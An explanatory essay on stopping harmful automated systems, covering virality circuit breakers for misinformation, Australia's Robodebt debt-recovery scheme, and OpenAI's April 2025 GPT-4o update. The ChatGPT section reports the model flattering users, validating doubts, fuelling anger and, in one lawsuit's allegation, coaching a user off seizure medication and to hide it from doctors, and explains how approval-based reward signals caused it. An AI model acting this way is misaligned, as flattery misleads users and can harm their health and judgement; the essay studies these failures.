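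### The proposal

In a February 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman suggested that platforms should have a duty to interrupt a post when it reaches "a certain threshold of circulation" and have a person check it. In August, the Center for American Progress developed the idea for posts about the coronavirus in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation*. That month, Goodman and Karen Kornbluh proposed a numerical threshold in *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*. The two August proposals differ in most respects.

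| | Center for American Progress | Goodman and Kornbluh |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sign | fast growth of a post that seems to be about the coronavirus | interactions with a post, such as shares, within 12 hours |
| Threshold | no number | 100,000 |
| What stops | recommendation by the platform (users can still share) | sharing (users can still view) |
| Restart rule | after a review by the platform or outside fact-checkers | after a reviewer finds no breach of the rules |

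Goodman and Kornbluh chose the 100,000 threshold by looking at the 300 most successful new Facebook posts from public pages on different days and finding the point above which a few posts clearly outperformed the rest. About 1 post in 10,000 crossed it, so reviewers would have about 100 to check for every million posts, which is manageable.

In ordinary moderation, a post keeps spreading while staff notice it and decide what to do. A breaker stops the spread first, so a slow decision no longer adds to the harm. Goodman and Kornbluh estimate that their breaker would have stopped the hydroxychloroquine video within a few hours. That could still be late, because the video would have had 5 million views after three hours if it spread at an even pace, though probably fewer if it was still speeding up.

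The restart rule is the weakest part of both versions because neither sets a deadline for the review. A stock market reopens after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has worked out why prices fell, but a paused post would stay paused until someone reviewed it. If the queue were long, pausing a news story would amount to removing it.

### Spread as branching

Suppose each share of a post leads to two more. The original post leads to two in the first generation, four in the second and eight in the third. After *g* generations the total is

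1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵍ = 2ᵍ⁺¹ − 1,

which comes to 2,047 posts after ten generations. The table gives the effect of halting all sharing earlier.

| Halt after generation | Posts in all | Share of the 2,047 prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 97% |
| 6 | 127 | 94% |
| 7 | 255 | 88% |
| 8 | 511 | 75% |
| 9 | 1,023 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,047 | 0% |

Each generation of delay lets through about twice as many additional posts as the one before. Waiting from the fifth generation to the sixth lets through 64 more posts, and waiting from the ninth to the tenth lets through 1,024 more.

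Pausing only the platform's recommendations is weaker than a complete halt because people keep sharing. If half of all new shares come from people who found the post through a recommendation, the pause cuts new shares per post from two to one. The seventh generation has 128 posts, so each of the next three would also have 128. The total would be 639 posts, compared with 255 under a complete halt.

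A limit on forwarding also lowers the growth rate, but it works from the start and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If each post leads to 1.5 more instead of two, the total after ten generations is only about 171, fewer than with a complete halt after the seventh. But the post keeps spreading, and by the seventeenth generation the total has passed 2,047, the number that doubling reaches in ten. The post dies out only if the growth rate is below one. At 0.8, the total never exceeds five on average.

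### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

The messaging service WhatsApp cannot review suspicious messages because encryption prevents it from reading them, but it can limit how many chats a user forwards a message to at once. Before July 2018 the maximum was 256, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020). That month, after rumours on the service had led to mob killings in India, WhatsApp began testing a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, Fortune reported. It extended the limit of five to all users in January 2019. On 7 April 2020 WhatsApp announced that users could forward messages that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time.

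The company said its earlier limits had reduced all forwarding by 25 per cent. Later that April it told reporters that the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70 per cent worldwide since the new limit (reported in 9to5Google, 2020). That is plausible, because if everyone had been sending such messages to five chats and now sent them to one, the number would have fallen by 80 per cent, even without counting the effect on later rounds of forwarding.

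The 70 per cent figure is still weak evidence about misinformation. WhatsApp did the counting itself and included jokes and prayers as well as false rumours. It reported the fall less than three weeks after announcing the limit, and forwarding had risen sharply at the start of the pandemic, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Users can also get round the limit by forwarding a message to one chat after another.

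Users can also avoid the forwarding count. *Don't Break the Chain*, a study of about 10 million messages in 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, found the restrictions easy to circumvent. WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label was missing from 59 per cent of the duplicated content that should have carried it. One likely reason is that saving a picture and posting it again starts a new count.

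Forwarding limits might also fail to stop a rumour because they count chats, and a chat can be a group. In 2019 a WhatsApp group could have 256 members, so someone who forwarded a message to five full groups could reach 1,275 other people. If only 1 in 200 of them did the same, each forwarder would produce about six more forwarders. Even with a limit of one group, each would produce about 1.3, and the message would keep spreading until it ran out of new readers.

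De Freitas Melo, Coimbra Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256. To make the simulation realistic, they collected images from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around each country's election, and linked any two groups that shared a member. In the simulation, people who saw a message had some chance of passing it on to their other groups, up to the limit. Low limits slowed the spread at least tenfold, but a highly contagious message still reached everyone.

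The design of the simulation partly explains this result. In its basic version, nobody loses interest in a message, so any limit can only delay the spread. De Freitas Melo and colleagues therefore gave messages a limited life. With a limit of five chats, a message that circulated for 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users. Most real messages disappear quickly, and about 80 per cent of the images lasted no more than two days. But in India, where messages moved fastest, two days could be long enough to reach half the users in these groups. Private chats, where most WhatsApp conversations take place, might behave differently.

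Around the fiftieth round, many simulated users had seen the message but few had passed it on. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest disabling forwarding for a harmful message at that point. A forwarding limit would give such a breaker more time to act before the harm is large. On WhatsApp, though, encryption makes it hard to know which message to stop.

### How much a breaker might achieve

No platform has let outside researchers test a virality breaker on its users, so the best estimate comes from another simulation. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) used 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of attention to false or misleading stories about the 2020 US election. They fitted a model to each burst, then reran the model with various measures to reduce the spread.

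| Simulated measure | Fall in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Breaker that cuts "virality" by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that make users share 10% less | 26.4% |

The third result looks remarkable, because a 10 per cent cut does almost as much as complete removal. But the cut is larger than it sounds. In the model, the expected number of posts in the next five minutes is

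exp(*α* + *βv*),

where *v* is virality (a measure of how many people have recently been exposed), *α* sets the background level of posting and *β* the effect of virality. Since *v* is in the exponent, reducing it by 10 per cent can reduce posting by much more. If *βv* is 7, for example, the cut takes 0.7 off the exponent and halves the number of posts at once. A platform that merely made each post 10 per cent less visible should expect a smaller benefit.

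The first three results also hold only if the platform catches every false story. If it removed a fifth of them after four hours, and the stories were of similar size, total posts would fall by only about 11 per cent.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated a package of modest measures. It applied a breaker to 5 per cent of stories after two hours, removed a fifth of those stories after four hours, used prompts that reduced sharing by 10 per cent, and banned large or verified accounts that spread three false stories. Accounts that Twitter had already removed stayed banned. Together these measures reduced posts by 53.3 per cent, and a stricter package reduced them by 63 per cent. The breaker can have contributed little to the 53.3 per cent reduction, because it applied to so few stories. Most of the reduction must have come from the prompts and bans, which do not depend on anyone spotting a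 particular story in time.

The model reproduced the observed number of posts well, but it may not predict how people would respond to a breaker. They might post screenshots or move to another platform. The count also covers all discussion of a false story, presumably including some posts that corrected it.

### Facebook's emergency measures

In August 2020 the journalist Casey Newton reported that Facebook was trying out a virality breaker. Around the US election that November, the company switched on temporary "break glass" measures, which among other things reduced the reach of posts that its software classified as likely to be false or to incite violence. It withdrew many of these measures after the vote. False claims that the election had been stolen kept spreading, and when a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook turned some of the measures back on.

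Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, said in 2021 that the company had returned to its old settings after the 2020 US election because it put growth before safety. Facebook replied that it had adjusted its emergency measures as the warning signs changed, that it had kept the ones it needed into February, and that it was wrong to blame their withdrawal for the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these accounts without a rule, published beforehand, for when to lift the measures. If the rule had been to keep them until false claims about the election result fell below a stated level, anyone with the data could have checked whether Facebook followed it.

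The Twitter data suggest that such a rule should not lift restrictions as soon as the first surge subsides. Only 40 per cent of the posts about a false story came during its largest burst, and 25 per cent came afterwards.

### Free expression, true news and control of the threshold

The US First Amendment restrains only the government, so a company may adopt a virality breaker voluntarily, but a law requiring one would be harder to defend in court. Frischmann and Benesch, who favour building delays and prompts into online services, call the amendment a major obstacle to almost any regulation of how those services are designed. A Techdirt article argues that a recommendation is an opinion and therefore protected speech, even when an algorithm makes it. If so, an order to stop recommending a post would restrict the platform's own speech.

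Goodman replies that measures that apply regardless of what a post says are among the few kinds of regulation that fit American free-speech law. This is a good defence of a limit like WhatsApp's, which applies to every message. It works less well for her own breaker, because posts are paused regardless of content but then reviewed for what they say. The Center for American Progress's version depends on content from the start, since it targets posts about the coronavirus.

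True news can also spread fast, so a breaker based on interaction counts would pause election results or a wildfire warning as easily as a hoax. If 100 posts crossed the threshold in a day and 10 were harmful, the other 90 would be false trips. If reviewers clear each post in 20 minutes, the pauses do little damage, but a six-hour delay to an evacuation notice could cost lives. Goodman and Kornbluh accept that virality is not itself the problem and rely on the pause being short. The Center for American Progress would reduce false trips by giving priority in review to posts that resemble debunked falsehoods or come from accounts with a record of spreading them, but this would make new falsehoods from new accounts harder to catch.

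A single national threshold also misses small but serious cases. A false message that the polls have closed in one town could keep thousands of people from voting without coming near 100,000 interactions. Goodman and Kornbluh suggest separate local thresholds for such posts.

Whoever sets the threshold can influence which posts people see. A platform has the best data but might set the threshold too high, because fast-spreading posts bring in advertising money. Goodman and Kornbluh want platforms to be open about how their breakers work. But publishing the threshold makes it easier to manipulate, a problem related to the magnet effect in stock markets. Campaigners could spread a claim across many copies that each stay below 100,000, or buy fake interactions to push an opponent's post over the threshold so that it is paused. A platform could make both tactics harder by counting all copies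 of a claim together and ignoring suspicious accounts. It could also keep the exact number secret but show it to independent auditors. Goodman argued in a February essay that such auditors should have access to records of changes in platforms' amplification policies.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, announced that it would end its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States. A circuit breaker that depends on review would have to rely on the company's own staff or its users to review Facebook posts there. A forwarding limit needs no reviewers, but it slows accurate messages, such as evacuation notices, as much as hoaxes.

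## Robodebt: an automated system that ran on despite warnings

Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The government used it to claim money unlawfully from about 433,000 people, although its own lawyers had questioned the method before the first letter went out. A virality breaker has to work within hours, but Robodebt ran for more than four years, so the people in charge had ample time to stop it.

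A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints much of the report's overview, the main source for the history below.

### How averaging created debts

The Department of Social Services made welfare policy, and the Department of Human Services paid the benefits through its Centrelink offices. The amount due depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was high enough to reduce the benefit, and the person did not explain the difference, the program recorded a debt.

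In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job. From January to June she receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. Under simplified rules, she can earn $100 a fortnight without affecting her benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Her employer has told the tax office that it paid her $26,000 during the financial year, without giving exact dates.

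| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty raises it to $6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but she claimed no benefit then, so this does not reduce the debt. The error always disadvantages people who claim only while out of work. An article in Austaxpolicy, whose author also wrote an expert report for the Commission, notes that averaging also suits students badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

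### From 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff chose about 20,000 files in which an overpayment looked most likely. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details.

Robodebt removed most of this work. The department now treated the mismatch as grounds for a debt unless the person could disprove it. People might have to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people had to reply online. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, wrote that the scheme had "shifted complex fact finding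 and data entry functions from the department to the individual", as quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017).

The scheme began as a pilot in 2015. The last stage of a limited online release in 2016 involved about 1,000 people. After the full launch that September, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, the same number of files it had once investigated in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

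### Why the pilot protected nobody

The rollout was nominally staged, but the department launched the full system without properly evaluating the pilot. The government's chief measure of success was savings. It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years (all sums are in Australian dollars), mostly through Robodebt. A wrong debt counts towards savings just as a correct one does until someone overturns it, so a pilot judged by savings looks better the more wrong debts it produces.

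Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilot made contact, an alarmingly low figure. Human Services applied averaging to people who did not respond, although many had moved house or no longer checked their Centrelink messages.

Finding out how many debts were wrong would have taken little work, because the department already had the power to obtain pay details from employers. It could have checked 300 averaged debts at random. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong debt even if only 1 in 100 is wrong. The true rate was probably far higher. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) mentions a reported error rate of 20 per cent, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 weekly notices. The basis of that figure is unclear, and it may well be too low, since nobody was checking the cases of people who never replied.

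### The warnings in order

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law, and its policy staff say the debts may be wrong | The proposal that Cabinet's budget committee approves in March 2015 omits both averaging and the legal doubt |
| December 2016 – January 2017 | Newspapers report wrong debts and a suicide, and the national welfare council writes to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme |
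| January – April 2017 | The Ombudsman asks whether averaging is legal | Officials mislead him, and his report does not challenge its legality |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Human Services corrects the individual cases and carries on |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody has it finalised or acts on it |
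| March 2019 | Government solicitors say averaging cannot prove the debt in a Federal Court case | Human Services recalculates that debt to zero and seeks further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agrees | The government settles a second case and stops relying on averaging alone on 19 November |

The first warning came in February 2015, when officials told ministers that the law would have to change, but by early March the proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. The Commission found that the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a manager at Human Services had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while the proposal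 was being prepared. It concluded that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Its other finding of corruption concerned a senior Social Services official who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman had obtained the 2014 advice only after pressing for it. Officials told him it was out of date because people could now correct the tax office's figures, but the original plan had also allowed this. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017), better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the scheme's problems. But the Ombudsman also accepted in his report that the program's rules matched the law, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

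The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn welfare decisions, so its rulings should have been harder to ignore. If Human Services disagreed with a ruling on an important point of law, it was supposed to refer the case to Social Services, which could appeal to the tribunal's higher level. An appeal might have settled the question for everyone. Instead, Human Services obeyed each ruling for the person concerned and kept using averaging on others. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level rulings, so few outsiders could see that they formed a pattern.

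### Noticing the harm and being willing to stop it

In the timing condition, *L* is the detection lag, *D* is the time to decide, and *S* is the time to stop the system. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) dates the scheme from about July 2015 and quotes the Commission's finding that its "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017. On those dates, *L* was about 18 months. The scheme was halted in November 2019, so *D* was about 34 months, or nearly two-thirds of the total, and *S* was negligible by comparison.

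This split favours the government. If the legal advice of 2014 counts as recognition, *L* was zero and the government spent all 52 months deciding. If the harm began with the full launch in September 2016, *L* was about four months and *D* was still 34 months. Better monitoring could have shortened only *L*. In its 2023 response to the Commission, the Australian Government noted that most of the people affected were targeted after the problems had become apparent.

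Incentives help explain why the decision to stop took so long. By stopping, the department and its ministers would have lost savings already counted in the budget, a form of entrenchment, and would have had to admit that earlier debts were unlawful. Continuing harmed mostly people with little money or influence. Officials could therefore know much about the harm and still have reasons not to ask the question that would force them to act. The draft legal advice of August 2018 is the clearest example, because a final version would have been much harder to ignore.

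According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 while it made improvements, and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report in April. The Royal Commission's overview describes the scheme as continuing, so the pause may have been only partial. Either way, the restart relied on an all-clear that officials had obtained by deception.

### The government's defence

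Ministers argued in early 2017 that the government was rightly recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed. Officials added that averaging was a last resort for people who had not provided better information when given the chance.

Parts of this were true. Some people had been overpaid, and the department had used averaging before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) accepted that the calculation was the same but noted that it used different information. Staff had used averaging in limited circumstances, often when the person agreed that it reflected their real earnings. Robodebt applied it automatically to people who might never have seen the letter. The "last resort" argument came from legal advice that cited no statute or court ruling to support it.

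The Commission found that the claim that nothing had changed was false, and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. This made people less likely to complain, and complaints were one of the few signs of harm visible to outsiders.

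Former ministers later offered a different defence, that the government had stopped the program when it learned of the problems. The Australian Government called this "demonstrably false" in 2023. The opposing party was in power by then, but the dates support its assessment.

### What the government repaid

In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected through averaging and to cancel the remaining debts. Beach puts the unlawful claims at at least $1.763 billion, of which the government had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 people. A class action settlement approved in 2021 gave them about $112 million more.

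The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen. These supported a more serious allegation, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation and up to $60 million for administration. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which may pay more. The last individual payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

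AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The two settlements and the unlawful claims add up to about that sum, so the figure probably includes money the government had no right to.

Refunds can reverse only part of the damage. Beach refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt. The new settlement allows claims from people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died in such a case. For those families, *H* (the time before the harm became lasting) was far shorter than the four years the scheme ran.

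### Appeals as a circuit breaker

A breaker for such a scheme could pause all averaged debts when the share of appeals that succeed reaches a set level. Suppose people win 10 per cent of appeals under the old, manual system, and the breaker trips at 20 per cent. After 10 rulings, two successes would be enough to trip it, which would happen by chance about 26 per cent of the time even if the new system were no worse. After 50 rulings, it would take ten successes, and the chance of a false trip would fall to about 2.5 per cent. If half the appeals deserved to succeed, 50 rulings would almost certainly trip it. At 20,000 notices a week, even one appeal per 1,000 notices would produce 50 appeals in under three weeks, although the rulings would take longer.

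The success rate of appeals is an imperfect measure of the error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while many others with wrong debts pay because they cannot understand the notice or face a hearing. A sharp rise above the old success rate is still a good reason to stop and check.

The restart rule would matter just as much. In January 2017 the department could have kept averaging off until the Solicitor-General confirmed it was lawful. When officials sought that advice in 2019, it took about six months to arrive, and the halt followed about two months later. If they had begun the same steps in January 2017, the scheme would probably have ended about two years earlier. Ministers who wanted the savings had little reason to impose such a rule on themselves, so Parliament would have had to write it into the law that authorised the scheme.

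A determined department could still evade the breaker, and Robodebt suggests several ways:

- It could concede strong cases before a ruling, as Human Services tried to do in the Federal Court. The count would have to treat every concession as a successful appeal.
- It could discourage appeals by sending notices that nobody understands, so that the number of rulings stays below the minimum. A low response rate should therefore trigger a check of its own.
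- It could restart the count by relaunching the program. According to Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, Robodebt went through several versions under different names. The rule should cover the method of calculation, whatever the program is called.

Opponents of a sound scheme could try the reverse and bring their strongest cases first to force a pause. This is harder than buying fake interactions on social media, because a tribunal has to agree with each appeal.

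The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal rulings, giving departments a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and either finalising draft legal advice within three months or recording why not. It also recommended stopping collection while a person disputes a debt, which protects people who complain but leaves the program running for everyone else. It did not propose an automatic pause for a whole program. Its proposed body to audit automated decisions could fill part of that gap. The body could check a random sample of debts against payslips every month, including those of people who never appealed, so neither the department nor its critics would choose the cases.

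## ChatGPT: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

Robodebt's managers judged the scheme by its savings, and every wrong debt added to those savings. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it judged an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, largely by how much users liked it. The updated ChatGPT flattered people, which people tend to like. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the earlier version it restored also flattered people, though less.

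### How approval outweighed quality

Sycophancy in a chatbot means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reprints a reply in which GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, called a user's idea of selling excrement on a stick "genius". The user reported that ChatGPT had also recommended investing $30,000 in the idea. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more worrying behaviour, in which the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

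OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. These signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

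In an invented example, a model can answer a question about a bad business plan honestly or with flattery. The honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while the flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on users' ratings. If *w* is the weight on users' ratings, an answer's total score is (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × ratings.

| Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
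|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer beats the honest one once *w* exceeds one third. Suppose two separate changes each raise *w* by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead and so passes its own tests, but together they put the flattering answer ahead. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where each change had looked beneficial by itself.

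### Why the A/B test pointed the wrong way

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | did not block the release |
| A/B test with a small number of users | users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | some testers thought it felt slightly off |
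| Test for sycophancy | none |

The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but a few testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people who used the update in the A/B test were also more likely to come back every day. They also report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

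Most of the tests discussed so far missed a harm because it was too rare, too slow or dependent on other users. Unlike a crash, flattery raises users' ratings, so the fault showed up in this A/B test as an improvement. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The Therac-25's dose chambers had a similar flaw, because the overdose made them read low.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply about it. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The replies either approved or disapproved of the participant's conduct.

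| Measure | Change with approving replies |
|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 25 to 62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10 to 28% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9 to 15% higher |
| Willingness to return with similar questions | 13% higher |

The last two measures closely resemble the ones that favoured the update in OpenAI's A/B test, and they rose while people's judgement got worse. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The experiments had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. They also covered only a single conversation.

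A better test would leave the judgement to someone other than the user. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. With 2,000 posts, the random error is about 2 percentage points, so a company could detect a rise of 5 points by running the same posts through its old and new versions before releasing an update.

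### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and, late that night, changes the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

In the timing condition, *L* was about three days and *D* a few hours. *S* was a matter of hours for the new instructions and up to two days for the full rollback. The first users had the faulty version for about five days in total. The stopping mechanism worked well for a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But if the testers' unease counts as recognition, *L* was zero and the whole delay came from the decision to release the update.

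Users' complaints revealed excessive flattery that their ratings had not shown. People in the A/B test probably judged ChatGPT's replies one at a time, and people enjoy praise when nobody else seems to be getting it. After the release, they could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was praising everyone lavishly.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B results looked good. These changes give uneasy testers more influence, but they don't set a threshold, so managers still have to decide how much unease should block a launch.

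### A rollback to a faulty version

A rollback helps only if the earlier version was sound. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, more or less admitted this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o stayed the default until August, when GPT-5, a less flattering model, replaced it.

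In March, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. He asked staff to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters later found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

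Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology, and some users became so dependent on their AI friends that they said they needed them to manage depression. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Counting people in distress

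OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
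| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. The figures are not evidence that ChatGPT caused the distress, because psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in every population and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. The figures also date from after GPT-5's release. OpenAI was not looking for signs of distress like these in April, so it probably cannot tell whether the update made them more common.

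Software that looks for something rare also flags many people by mistake. In an invented example, 500 of every million users show real signs of psychosis. The software finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else, about 300 people. It reports 700 cases per million, or 0.07 per cent, and more than 40 per cent of them are wrong.

An A/B test could provide much better evidence if it measured distress instead of approval. The formula used earlier for vaccine trials gives the group sizes needed. If 0.07 per cent of people show signs of psychosis in a normal week, detecting a version that doubles the rate takes about 34,000 people in each group. Detecting a rise of one tenth takes about 2.4 million per group. Two groups of that size would have been less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025. The test would need preset limits for stopping early, like those in the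 RotaTeq trial.

OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before release. On deliberately difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. These tests measure the quality of replies but not how users are doing months later.

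### Studies lasting weeks or a year

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different types of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to use it, so some may have used it more because their month was going badly. They also averaged only about five minutes a day, whereas some of the people in the newspaper's cases talked to ChatGPT for many hours.

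*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids the first problem because the researchers assigned 1,400 American adults a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The main finding is the one in the title. The comparisons with the other two chatbots are the most informative, because the group without a chatbot had no task between the surveys and may have differed for that reason alone.

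*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a more relevant length of time but has a weaker design. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Using the characters for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. However, users chose for themselves how to use the characters, and nearly two-thirds dropped out of the study. The paper corrects for the dropouts statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about people who did not answer the second survey.

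### The lawsuits

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, filed one of them over his months of conversations with ChatGPT. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three new suits on 16 October 2026. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states have also sued. On 27 October, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, alleged that GPT-4o had planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy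 Patient off Medication* notes that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI has not yet answered them in court. The company called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

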